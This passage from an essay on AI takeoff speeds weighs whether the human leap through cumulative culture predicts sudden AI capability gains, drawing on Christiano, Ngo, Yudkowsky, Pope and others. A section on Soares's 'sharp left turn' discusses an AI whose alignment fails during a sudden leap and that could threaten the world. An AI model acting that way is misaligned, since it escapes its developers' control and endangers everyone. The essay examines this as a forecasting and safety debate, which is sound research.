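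A small difference in how reliably animals copy one another could explain this. Suppose that one individual in each generation knows a technique, and that one learner copies it successfully with probability *p*. If the learner fails, the technique dies out. It certainly lasts one generation, lasts a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. Its expected life in generations is

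1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

At 90 percent fidelity, the technique lasts 10 generations on average, and at 95 percent it lasts 20. The five-point improvement in copying halves the rate of failure, which doubles how long the technique lasts. At 99 percent, it lasts 100 generations.

This formula rises smoothly, and the threshold appears only when learners also make improvements. Suppose each technique produces an average of 0.07 improved versions per generation, and the old and new versions survive or die out independently. Over its lifetime, a technique then produces an average of 0.7 improved versions if fidelity is 90 percent and 1.4 if it is 95 percent. After ten rounds of improvement, a hundred original techniques have about 3 descendants at 90 percent fidelity and about 2,900 at 95 percent. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile has the same kind of threshold, with neutrons multiplying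 instead of techniques.

Lewis and Laland simulated the culture of a whole group. The group starts with two of ten possible basic techniques. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another basic technique, combines two that it has, modifies one or loses one. A higher chance of loss represents less accurate copying. Complex culture developed only when that chance was 0.5 or less, and complexity rose sharply between 0.5 and 0.4. The chance of loss explained 75 percent of the variation in their overall measure of cumulative culture, whereas the rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

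The position of this threshold follows almost directly from the design of the model. If the chance of a loss is *L*, the average change in the number of techniques at each step is about

(1 − *L*) − *L* = 1 − 2*L*

The group gains techniques when *L* is below a half and loses them when it is above. At 0.4, the group should gain about 1,000 over the whole simulation. Lewis and Laland also let the four rates vary independently and found that losses still mattered most. But they had no measurements of how faithfully any species copies, so the model shows only that a small improvement could have been enough.

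Another simulation gives a possible reason why only humans made the leap. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, when populations already relied on social learning, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions if copying was more than 85 percent accurate. When the simulated animals started out learning mostly by themselves, which is more realistic, the necessary accuracy was close to 100 percent. An animal that copies well gains little if those around it know nothing worth copying. The model's assumptions were deliberately chosen to make social learning difficult, which may exaggerate the result.

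Experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether cumulative culture depends on teaching. In these experiments, chains of volunteers make paper aeroplanes, baskets or stone tools, each person learning from the one before. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, the products are more likely to improve if the volunteers can teach or talk to each other. But *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that tools improved along the chain even without specialised, accurate forms of social learning, and concludes that teaching is useful but not essential. The volunteers already had human brains and a lifetime of human culture, so the experiments are a poor guide to how cumulative culture began.

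It is also unclear when human ancestors crossed such a threshold. Many archaeologists think *Homo erectus* already had cumulative culture, because hand axes take considerable skill to make. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills evolved later, because *Homo erectus* brains grew on a schedule more like a chimpanzee's and there are few signs of cultural differences between *Homo erectus* groups.

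People have kept improving copying since then. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn by watching adults, many herding societies use more explicit instruction, and compulsory schooling came with the Industrial Revolution. Genes may have made accurate copying possible, but culture has also improved its accuracy.

### More people, more inventions

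Populations with much the same brains have had very different technologies. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, attributed part of the difference to population size. Everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it, so technology should advance faster in a larger population even if its members are no more inventive.

Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations, which then had little contact for about 10,000 years, creating a natural experiment. Kremer compared population density in each region in 1500, as a measure of how much food its technology could produce. The Old World had almost five people per square kilometre, the Americas fewer than 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. By this measure, larger landmasses had more advanced technology. This fits his theory, but he had only a handful of regions to compare,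 and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

Tasmania, which lost its land connection to Australia at about the same time, is the most disputed case. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish bones in its older sites but not in those from roughly the last 3,500 years. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich argued that the island had too few people to maintain difficult skills.

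In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and the best of these becomes the next generation's model. The average change in skill each generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much the copies vary. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who outdoes the master, so skill grows only if

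*N* > e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β, the group needs about 620 learners. If α is nine times β, it needs about 4,550, more than the lowest estimates of Tasmania's population before colonisation. A group that suddenly shrinks could therefore keep its simple skills and gradually lose its harder ones.

Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, replied that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for how they lived. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment than on population size. People may also stop fishing because they have found better food. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared fishing tools from ten island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not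 explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the theory and much of the evidence for it.

The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to be strong evidence, but in the experiments that *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews, larger or partly connected groups improved more. Still, the case for culture doesn't depend on Henrich being right, because differences in brains aren't needed to explain why only some societies had writing and metal tools in 1500.

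### Apes in human homes

If culture were the whole explanation, a chimpanzee raised in a human family should develop roughly human abilities. Several families have raised one. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. At first Gua was ahead of Donald on many practical tasks, but she never learned to speak. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, by which time Donald had begun to imitate Gua's food bark.

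Kanzi, a bonobo raised around researchers who communicated with symbols and spoken English, went further. *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (Savage-Rumbaugh et al., 1993) reported that he responded correctly to 72 percent of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. This supports Leavens and colleagues' complaint that ordinary captive apes give a misleading picture of what their species can do.

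But the girl's abilities soon went far beyond Kanzi's. No ape has learned algebra or read a science book, even after years of daily contact with people who could explain both. Few apes have had such an upbringing, and none has had a full human education, but the gap is so large that better teaching probably wouldn't close it. The third premise of the chimpanzee argument is therefore partly right, because the difference in brains was necessary for the leap.

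The human brain was not sufficient by itself either. A child who grew up without any human culture would acquire few distinctively human abilities. If achievement depends on something like brain multiplied by culture, we can't attribute a definite share of it to culture. For example, a brain twice as good with ten times as much culture would achieve twenty times as much, and removing either improvement would lose at least half of that.

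Culture also does not explain why the human brain could absorb so much, which Yudkowsky's argument from generality addresses. His argument is stronger because most human achievements came late. People had the capacity to learn physics for tens of thousands of years before there was any physics to learn, so natural selection can't have favoured them for learning it.

The reply is that culture has made physics much easier to learn. Good notation, simplified steps and years of schooling let many teenagers follow ideas that almost nobody could have discovered. Human generality looks less impressive when we consider how much work earlier people put into adapting knowledge to the human mind. But the same lessons have not worked on any other ape, so Yudkowsky still seems right that humans already had some general ability for teaching to build on.

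### Sudden in genes, in culture or in neither

The human leap was genetically sudden if a small, late mutation supplied a crucial ability such as grammar. Fossils show no such jump, since brain size rose through several intermediate stages and brain shape changed gradually. But they can't rule out such a mutation, because a change in the brain's wiring would leave no fossil. A sudden genetic change is the version of the leap most favourable to hard takeoff, because a slightly earlier brain could look almost the same and achieve very little.

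If the leap came from a sudden change in culture, the important event was that early humans began copying each other reliably enough for knowledge to accumulate. This change could have been abrupt even if its results took a very long time to appear. If the stock of techniques had begun to grow by only 0.1 percent a generation, nobody alive would have noticed, but over the 12,000 generations since *Homo sapiens* appeared, it would have grown about 160,000-fold. A forecaster who tracked only technology would have seen a long series of intermediate stages, as in a soft takeoff, and would have missed the abrupt change without a way to measure copying.

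There may also have been no sudden step. In the simplest form of Kremer's theory, a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, because more people produce more inventions and more inventions feed more people. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. Almost all the growth then happens near the end, even though the process is the same throughout. World population roughly followed this pattern until the 1960s, when its growth rate began to fall. On this account, the Moon landing came late because the earlier doublings were slow, and the explanation doesn't depend on anything special about the astronauts' brains.

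## What evolution selected for, and what AI developers select for

The ancestors of today's chimpanzees had as long as ours to develop cumulative culture, but they never did. Christiano thinks this is because natural selection did not favour it. A chimpanzee's life depends on skills such as finding fruit and getting on with its group, and an ape can be very good at these without being any good at science.

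Christiano made this argument in 2018, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named it in 2020, according to the wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*. Christiano accepts that humans made an enormous leap, but he thinks it tells us more about how evolution works than about how intelligence does. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Natural selection did not favour technology, science or culture in chimpanzees. These abilities overlap only partly with the ones it did favour, so a simple change could still improve them enormously.
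2. A process that selects for one quality tends to improve that quality gradually, while other qualities can change very fast.
3. The payoff of a skill can rise quickly as an animal and its surroundings change. This happened to culture among our ancestors, and selection then began to work on it.
4. AI developers select for usefulness from the beginning, so AI will not go through a similar change.
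5. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise gradually.

He accepts that a single neural network can gain abilities suddenly during training, but he does not think the AI industry as a whole advances this way.

### A trait that selection ignores

A change in what selection favors can produce a leap in one ability, as an invented species illustrates. Each stage of its evolution adds ten points of ability, divided between foraging and copying others. For nine stages, copying hardly affects how many offspring an animal has, so foraging gains nine points a stage and copying gains one. Then the climate changes, no animal can find food without learned techniques, and copying gains nine points a stage while foraging gains one. The last column shows a second population, in which a breeder selects for copying from the first stage.

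| Stage | Foraging | Copying | Copying in the breeder's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 27 |
| 6 | 54 | 6 | 54 |
| 9 | 81 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 | 82 | 18 | 90 |
| 11 | 83 | 27 | 99 |
| 12 | 84 | 36 | 108 |

In the tenth stage, copying improves as much as it did in the previous nine together. Anyone who tracked only copying would see a jump, although evolution was working at the same pace all along. The breeder's animals improve steadily and reach 36 points in the fourth stage instead of the twelfth.

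Christiano expects AI to resemble animals bred for a purpose, which fits his view that the first general AIs will come early and be rather weak. He has said that a mind as smart as a crow could conceivably outdo humans at science and engineering if someone designed it for those tasks. If so, an AI at the chimpanzee stage could be very valuable, even though chimpanzees can't do such work.

But the example assumes that each point of copying contributes about equally to technology. Suppose instead that copying contributes nothing below 30 points, and that techniques accumulate rapidly above that level. The animals shaped by evolution cross this threshold between the eleventh and twelfth stages, and the breeder's animals cross it between the third and fourth. Steady selection makes the jump happen earlier but doesn't prevent it.

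Christiano's argument therefore applies only to jumps that come from a change in what selection favours, but most of his critics think the human leap may have come from a threshold in the ability itself.

A reader asked Christiano about a version of the chimpanzee argument that compares people with each other. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain about the same size as an average person's but was far better at technical work. Christiano replied that his explanation still applies, but less strongly, because natural selection came closer to favouring technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

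### Why large brains rarely pay

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman explained why natural selection would not favor an ability as valuable as intelligence. The brain uses about a fifth of an adult's energy and an even larger share of a young child's. For most of history, infectious disease killed a very large share of people, and it killed more of them during famines, so needing a fifth less food could easily save someone's life.

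A large brain also needs time to learn, and most animals die young. Shulman's example is a small mammal or lizard with a 50 percent chance of dying every few months. If it spends ten of these periods learning, the chance that it lives to use what it has learned is

(1 − risk per period)^(number of periods) = 0.5^10 = 1/1,024

Ten periods of learning must therefore be worth far more than one to make up for the animals that die before they finish. The table shows how much more at different levels of risk.

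| Risk of death per period | Share alive after ten periods | How much more ten periods of learning must be worth than one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 512 times |
| 20% | 11% | 7.5 times |
| 10% | 35% | 2.6 times |
| 2% | 82% | 1.2 times |

If the risk falls from 50 to 10 percent, a long childhood goes from ruinous to reasonable, even though the animal's brain hasn't changed. Christiano has in mind this kind of rapid change in a trait's net benefit.

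Our ancestors were already large, long-lived animals, and Shulman thinks language and technology then made their brains more useful. A child among knowledgeable people who teach learns more useful skills from each minute of attention. Some of those skills, such as hunting and making fire, also help feed a larger brain. People's motives changed too. Adults keep playing, which is unusual among animals, and people are more eager than other primates to copy each other.

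Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, asked why other social animals had not evolved the same way, given how well it worked for humans. Shulman answered that a trait spreads if animals with it leave more surviving offspring now, even if a different trait would have led to far more in a million years. Social animals do have larger brains on average, partly because they need to remember which group members have helped them and which are dangerous. A somewhat larger brain was enough for most of them, but it was still too small to develop language and technology easily.

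AI models don't have these drawbacks. Longer training doesn't expose a model to predators, and ten times as much computation costs roughly ten times as much. Developers also work in an economy that pays for jobs such as software engineering, where strong muscles and a good immune system matter much less than they do for a hunter.

Shulman's account strongly supports the claim that selection held intelligence back in most animals. It supports soft takeoff less clearly, because it includes a feedback loop in which better brains made further improvements more beneficial. Such a loop could produce rapid change even under constant selection. Shulman uses the comparison mainly to explain why he expects larger AI models to keep getting more capable.

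### Was culture within easy reach?

The most detailed critique of Christiano's argument is Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Ngo divides the argument into two questions and estimates the probability that the answer to each is yes:

- Could simple changes have made chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture? (50 percent)
- Will people keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful? (30 percent)

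He concentrates on culture because learning from other people is a large part of intellectual work, and because an early form of culture is easier to recognise than an early form of science. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he explained that by a simple change he meant one that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for early culture could produce. That is about 1.4 percent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

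Ngo notes that chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and social skills, such as reading emotions, but lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words, have no simple language of their own. He considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability | What this suggests about AI |
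|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful until an animal's other abilities are near the human level | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
| Selection does not directly favour the skills | 45% | Steady selection could prevent a leap |
| The skills are too complex for an animal without human-level abilities to acquire | 15% | Some skills could come quickly once an AI has the ones they depend on |

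Lewis and Laland's model of copying fits the idea that culture becomes useful abruptly, since better general skills could make copying accurate enough to cross the threshold. Ngo also cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whose work suggests that human brains grew to handle larger groups, where culture may be worth much more. A commenter objected that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so each skill may have its own copying threshold, and the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed this was a good point.

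Selection might also fail to favour culture because culture requires more than one animal. A speaker gains nothing from language without a listener. Speakers can also lie, and a listener who learns something useful may never give anything in return. But altruism evolved despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and Kevin Laland's *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony* suggests that language started the same way. Ngo finds it hard to see why chimpanzees would have evolved altruistic behaviour but not early culture, if culture would have been even more useful to them. He still considers a lack of selection for culture the most likely explanation, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

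The complexity of cultural skills is the hardest to judge. Human infants are remarkably good at learning language, which may depend on long earlier selection for general thinking. Grammar could be a complicated new adaptation, or it could reflect ways of thinking our ancestors already had.

These probabilities are rough guesses, as Ngo says. Shulman's account doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. An animal that dies young gains little from culture, and selection won't favour cultural skills, but a safer life could change both without improving the animal's mind.

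Ngo suggested a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. He thinks Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in human evolution, while Ngo himself leans slightly towards expecting something similar to the human leap. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, sided with Christiano, provided that the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. The same condition applies to AI developers, who can only select for an ability gradually if they can recognise its early forms.

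### What developers might overlook

Developers could also miss a simple, powerful change for a long time. Ngo's example is AI researchers dismissing neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. He doubts that anyone would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example. AI researchers have humans as an example, but Ngo thought in 2020 that they had made little progress in understanding why human intelligence works.

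Discovering an overlooked idea doesn't have to cause a jump in progress, and AI Impacts' survey of past technologies suggests that it rarely does. Ngo thinks AI may be different because an optimiser such as gradient descent determines most of a modern AI system, and people choose only the general method.

Computing power therefore keeps growing while an idea goes undiscovered. If more computation can substitute for a good idea, this growth makes progress smoother. But if good ideas work by making better use of computation, an idea discovered later can cause a larger jump. Suppose that ability grows with the fourth root of computation under an old method and with the square root under a new one, and that computation grows tenfold a year.

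| Computation when the idea arrives | Ability with the old method | Ability with the new method | Years of earlier progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 4 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10,000 | 8 |

Computation takes four years to grow from 10,000 to 100 million, so a four-year delay doubles the size of the jump. Forecasters call this unused potential an *overhang*, because adding a small missing ingredient can release it all at once.

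Ngo is very uncertain, but his best guess is that ideas and computation could once substitute for each other, when AI programs relied heavily on knowledge of particular subjects. He thinks they now increasingly make each other more valuable, as researchers accept the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computation tend to beat hand-built knowledge. He also thinks forecasters should compare AI with fields in which an essential resource became exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing, rather than with technology in general.

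Even when developers know what they want, they may not be able to specify it to an optimiser, because good feedback and the right training environment can be hard to provide. They might train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalise, as happened with GPT-3. Ngo calls the resulting mismatch between the abilities they want and the abilities they get *capabilities misspecification*. An AI could then lack an important ability for the same reason that chimpanzees do, because selection never favoured having a little of it. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* similarly objects that researchers have mostly used narrow substitutes for intelligence and may never have a true measure of it.

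These objections are stronger against the claim that developers select for intelligence than against Christiano's claim about usefulness. A company can find out whether customers will pay for an AI's work without knowing how to define intelligence. Training scores may differ from usefulness for a while, but competitors have a strong incentive to correct the difference.

Ngo also gives a reason to expect AI's economic value to rise smoothly even if developers overlook large ideas. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so an AI with serious weaknesses can still be very valuable, whereas a wild animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive.

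### What developers select for, and how well

Shah objected that Ngo was comparing how good evolution and developers are at optimising, when Christiano's argument depends on what each of them selects for. He gave the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand general relativity. Years of physics help the student learn algebra much faster than most beginners, so his ability in algebra jumps while his ability in physics does not. It would be odd to call this an oversight in how he learned algebra, since he was trying to learn physics.

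Evolution selected for reproductive success, not culture. Shah would expect continuous progress even from developers who were as bad at optimising as evolution, as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness. He added that better understanding could make jumps more likely, because it helps people find fundamental insights, as it did with nuclear weapons.

Ngo replied that culture eventually became very good for reproductive success, so one can also describe evolution as optimising for reproductive success badly. Shah agreed that this description wasn't wrong but didn't think it was useful for predicting anything. He preferred to drop words like "trying" and "dumb" and look only at what gets selected. He asked Ngo whether a monkey with a mutation that gave it a little culture would have more offspring, and made clear that he doubted it.

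If a small improvement in some crucial ability makes an AI model slightly better at work that people pay for, developers will probably find the ability early and improve it step by step. If a small improvement makes no difference, developers get no more guidance than evolution did, however much they want useful AI. Shah is right about what Christiano's argument depends on, but selecting for usefulness produces smooth progress only if small improvements make AI more useful.

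*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes a landscape in which each point is a possible mind and the height of the point is how well that mind performs. Evolution and gradient descent both move uphill in small steps, using only local information. If the landscape has cliffs, where performance rises suddenly, a process that always takes the steepest way up may be more likely to reach them than one that wanders. Selecting directly for intelligence could therefore make sudden jumps in performance more common.

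A commenter there replied that evolution did not select for general intelligence until very recently, so the long period before then is not evidence about whether progress is discontinuous. Progress after that could have been continuous but fast by evolutionary standards. This is a good defence of Christiano, but it leaves open whether AI progress will be smooth.

### General minds that nobody selected for

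Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Natural selection did not favour humans for useful skills such as building power stations either, yet they became general after a fairly small genetic change. Yudkowsky regards the possibility of such a change as a fact about minds that holds whatever developers select for.

He agreed that generality should develop at least somewhat differently if people select for it, and he saw early signs of this in the broad but shallow abilities of GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. He also found it plausible that AI would first become general with a mind less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's. But somebody could then run the same design with a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason why anything dramatic should take years to happen.

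Yudkowsky complained more broadly that Christiano was arguing from ignorance. In his view, Christiano showed that circumstances were different for evolution and then went back to assuming that progress is normally smooth. Yudkowsky wanted an explanation of how improvements in AI would turn into effects on the world.

This is a fair criticism, since different circumstances could make progress less smooth as well as smoother. But Yudkowsky's inference also has a gap. Humans are evidence that a small change can produce generality, but no one has ever bred apes for usefulness, so we don't know how useful a slightly less general mind could be. People who deliberately look for generality may first find a powerful form of it, or a weaker form that they can sell.

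### Who has to prove what

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the low rate of large jumps in past technologies, then looks for reasons AGI might be an exception. One proposed reason is the gap between humans and other apes. On this approach, people who expect a jump have to show why AI is unusual, so Christiano can answer their argument from human evolution just by showing that the human leap has another plausible explanation.

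He argued that the probability of his explanation limits how much the human leap should change anyone's mind. Let *p* be the chance that evolution would produce such a leap even if intelligence improves smoothly under steady selection. If intelligence does not improve smoothly, the chance of a leap is at most 1. The leap can therefore multiply the odds on a sudden jump in AI by no more than

1 ÷ *p*

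The table shows the effect on a forecaster who gave hard takeoff a one-in-three chance before considering human evolution. It simplifies by treating hard takeoff and a jump under steady selection as the same thing.

| Chance of a human-like leap if progress is smooth under steady selection | Most the odds can rise | Highest resulting chance of hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times | 36% |
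| 50% | 2 times | 50% |
| 25% | 4 times | 67% |
| 10% | 10 times | 83% |

Yudkowsky objects that theories which explain away inconvenient evidence often deserve a low probability to begin with. Here the biology gives Christiano some support. Shulman explains why the payoff of intelligence could change quickly, and Ngo mentions invasive species and runaway sexual selection as other rapid biological changes that are best understood as changes in what selection favours. This kind of explanation doesn't seem far-fetched, so a starting probability as low as 10 percent would be hard to justify.

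Christiano's argument seems to need a yes to both questions. By Ngo's estimates, the chance of that is 15 percent (0.5 × 0.3) if the answers are independent. A commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, rather than becoming about 85 percent confident that Yudkowsky's argument was correct. Ngo replied that the discussion was by then several levels below the original question, and that at each level he became less sure they were arguing about the right thing.

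There are other reasons not to rely on the 85 percent. Ngo said that the two questions were closely connected, and if they aren't independent, the probability that both answers are yes could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent under his estimates. Takeoff could also be soft even if this argument for it is wrong.

Christiano needs more evidence to predict smooth progress than to answer the chimpanzee argument. He has to show that small improvements in the most important abilities will bring roughly proportionate gains in usefulness. If, as he argues, selection was acting on something else most of the time, human evolution can't provide this evidence, so it has to come from other technologies and from AI itself.

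People who expect a hard takeoff still need an answer to Christiano's argument from financial incentives. They could answer that developers overlooked an idea, which would explain why nobody sold a weaker form of generality first, but nobody can name such an idea in advance or say how likely it is to exist.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* concludes that evolution is weak evidence for a discontinuity, while the commenter who defended Christiano thinks it is little evidence either way. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope makes a separate argument, based on how people learn within a lifetime, against inferring a sudden, broad gain in AI capabilities from evolution.

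## Whether AI could have its own version of the leap

Soares coined the term *sharp left turn* for the sudden, broad gain in AI capabilities that Pope doubts. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) guessed that some team will eventually build an AI that works well in fields far from its training, mastering physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world almost single-handedly. The team probably wouldn't need to train the AI for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

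Soares also predicts that the AI's alignment will fail at the moment of the leap. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to have children. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. But the leap and the alignment failure could each happen without the other, and only the leap bears on whether takeoff is soft.

Soares's evidence that AI could make a leap is that humans made one. Some people had told him that a larger organisation would have a slightly worse AI before a small team had a dangerous one, which is close to Christiano's argument. He answered that natural selection worked continuously and still produced a species that abruptly changed the trends in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. These examples are awkward for his argument because people first flew in 1783, about 300,000 years after *Homo sapiens*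 appeared. He knew that some readers would credit culture instead, and he chose not to argue the point further.

His reason to expect something similar in AI is that accurate thinking has a simple structure, much as arithmetic does. Many kinds of training should therefore teach an AI the same general lessons, which it can then use anywhere. He doesn't think this requires recursive self-improvement, since humans outdid other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He admits that most of the advance warning he expects is evidence people have already seen, so years of gradual progress would hardly count against his theory.

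### The channel that culture opened

Pope's 2023 reply starts from the premise that in most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit genes that natural selection has changed only slightly, and they begin learning again from almost nothing. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned.

Pope estimates the earlier loss by counting updates. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still accumulates information faster than evolution by a factor of

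1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

On this account, the human leap released an overhang. Brains had always acquired information far faster than genes, but almost none of what they learned was passed on. Individual brains could therefore improve smoothly, as the fossils suggest, while their effects on the world changed abruptly once people could build on what their parents knew. The estimate treats every update as equally informative, an assumption nobody can check. But even if it is off by a factor of a hundred, culture would still be more than 1,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

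AI developers don't throw away learning on anything like this scale. They put most of their computation into one large model and keep the result. Pope accepts that each new model starts from scratch, but it also uses far more computation than its predecessor, so the waste is small. If every model uses five times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

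as much as the newest. A developer who could somehow reuse all that work would gain 25 percent.

Pope also looked for AI methods in which a slow outer process designs a fast learner, as evolution does. One such method spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learner as on the outer process. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner part. Pope concludes that human evolution is no guide to AI. He compares human evolution to a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from that company.

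He still thinks takeoff could be fast, either because AIs do AI research or because they seek out new training data for themselves. He doesn't expect either to produce as large a relative jump as culture did.

### Replies to Pope

Pope's biology is too simple, because many animals pass on more than genes, for example when their young imitate them. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do it. If evolution had already produced this equipment for imitation, it's odd that such a large benefit went unused.

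Perhaps animals could copy one another well enough but had nothing very valuable to copy. Suppose a short idea gives anyone who copies it 50 percent more children. Animals might have the ability to copy it for millions of years before one of them discovers it, and the change would then be sudden. If a similar idea for AI remains undiscovered, Pope's comparison of learning rates can't rule out a leap.

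Pope's defenders answer that imitation conveys very little information compared with speech, and that other animals rarely improve on what they learn from others. Chimpanzee customs fit this answer, since they don't seem to accumulate. Pope is therefore wrong that genes were the only way to pass on improvements, but probably right that most improvements died with their inventors. His conclusion that evolution is irrelevant to AI also depends on knowing why humans leapt, and archaeologists still disagree about whether *Homo erectus* had cumulative culture.

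Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that explaining evidence doesn't make it worthless. If civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would have counted that as evidence against a sharp left turn, so its faster development must be at least slight evidence for one. He is right, but the evidence may be only slight.

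Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff closely resemble the process Pope says AI lacks. AIs that do AI research are like people working out how to teach others, and AIs that seek out training data are like people preparing lessons for their children. He notes that cultural transmission lasted tens of thousands of years before farming, farming thousands of years before industry, and industry centuries before the information age, which is now decades old. A takeoff of a few years would continue the series, and he considers that sharp enough. But each period had large, visible effects before the next one began, so the series fits an accelerating soft takeoff at least as well as a hard one.

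In a different reply, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) accepts much of what Pope says about culture but argues that he leaves out most of what makes it work. In his view, progress requires people to share ideas, reject the bad ones and keep building on the rest, and Pope's account covers only the sharing, which language models do very well. When a scientist discovers a mistake, she stops believing it, and the next textbook leaves it out. Byrnes argues that the public models of early 2025 had no good equivalent. They could notice a mistake during a conversation, but the correction was lost afterwards unless developers retrained them.

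In his example, a group of mathematicians spend a month shut in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new information, because they can judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense. An AI can improve in a similar way at chess or formal proofs, where software checks every result, but no software can check a military strategy or an economic theory that way. If AI lacks general judgment, it could still have a human-like leap ahead of it, even if it has had access to culture from the beginning.

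### Starting with a library

Early humans had little culture to learn, so being better at learning it brought little benefit, and culture stayed small because few could learn it. Language models don't have this problem because developers train them on an enormous stock of human writing from the start, and even a weak ability to use it improves their predictions. The stock also stays roughly the same size until AIs add a great deal to it. AI therefore won't go through the sudden change our ancestors did, when improvements in their ability to learn and growth in what was worth learning began to drive each other.

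This is a strong reason not to expect an exact repeat, and it supports Christiano's claim that steady selection produces steady progress. But the same store of recorded knowledge could make a later leap larger. The first people who learned well from others had only a few techniques to learn, and their descendants took hundreds of thousands of years to invent the rest. An AI with a much better way of learning would have most of human knowledge available from the start. Text may not be the only useful material either, and a new source of data could speed up AI progress as farming sped up human progress.

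Another reason to doubt a repeat is that, as Vinding points out, symbolic language and cumulative technology can begin only once. Physicists can already predict how the planets move very accurately, so a cleverer mind can improve the predictions only a little. Vinding quotes Hanson's argument that goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, so they should be able to understand the general nature of minds much more capable than their own.

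This is a good argument about understanding but a weaker one about power. Someone who knows the rules of chess can understand the aim of a chess program's moves and still lose every game. Vinding calls further growth in technology merely quantitative, but so was nearly all the growth in recorded history. Most of the growth in humanity's energy use came after people already had language and were improving on one another's tools. Byrnes similarly denies that the human leap was a single step from no science to some. He thinks an observer who skipped the next 100,000 years would be even more surprised than one who had skipped the last 100,000.

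The once-only argument therefore rules out a second invention of language, but not another large change in the rate of progress. Whether such a change could happen depends on what today's AI still lacks.

### Learning that lasts

A person who starts a new job keeps getting better at it for months, while a language model normally begins each conversation with no memory of the last. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines *continual learning* as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, which most current AI systems lack by default. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this lack to amnesia. A model stores a great deal of knowledge in its parameters and can hold hundreds of pages in its *context window*, the text it can consider at once, but nothing moves from the context window into the parameters.

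Pope is right that developers preserve what a model learns in training, but what it learns while working is usually lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when the animal dies. This loss is the closest match in AI to Pope's bottleneck.

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and doubted that anyone would solve it in the next few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. He expects AI to become much more valuable when someone does. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also sees the lack of continual learning as a major bottleneck. Anthropic head Dario Amodei sounded more hopeful that August and said his company had some evidence on the question.

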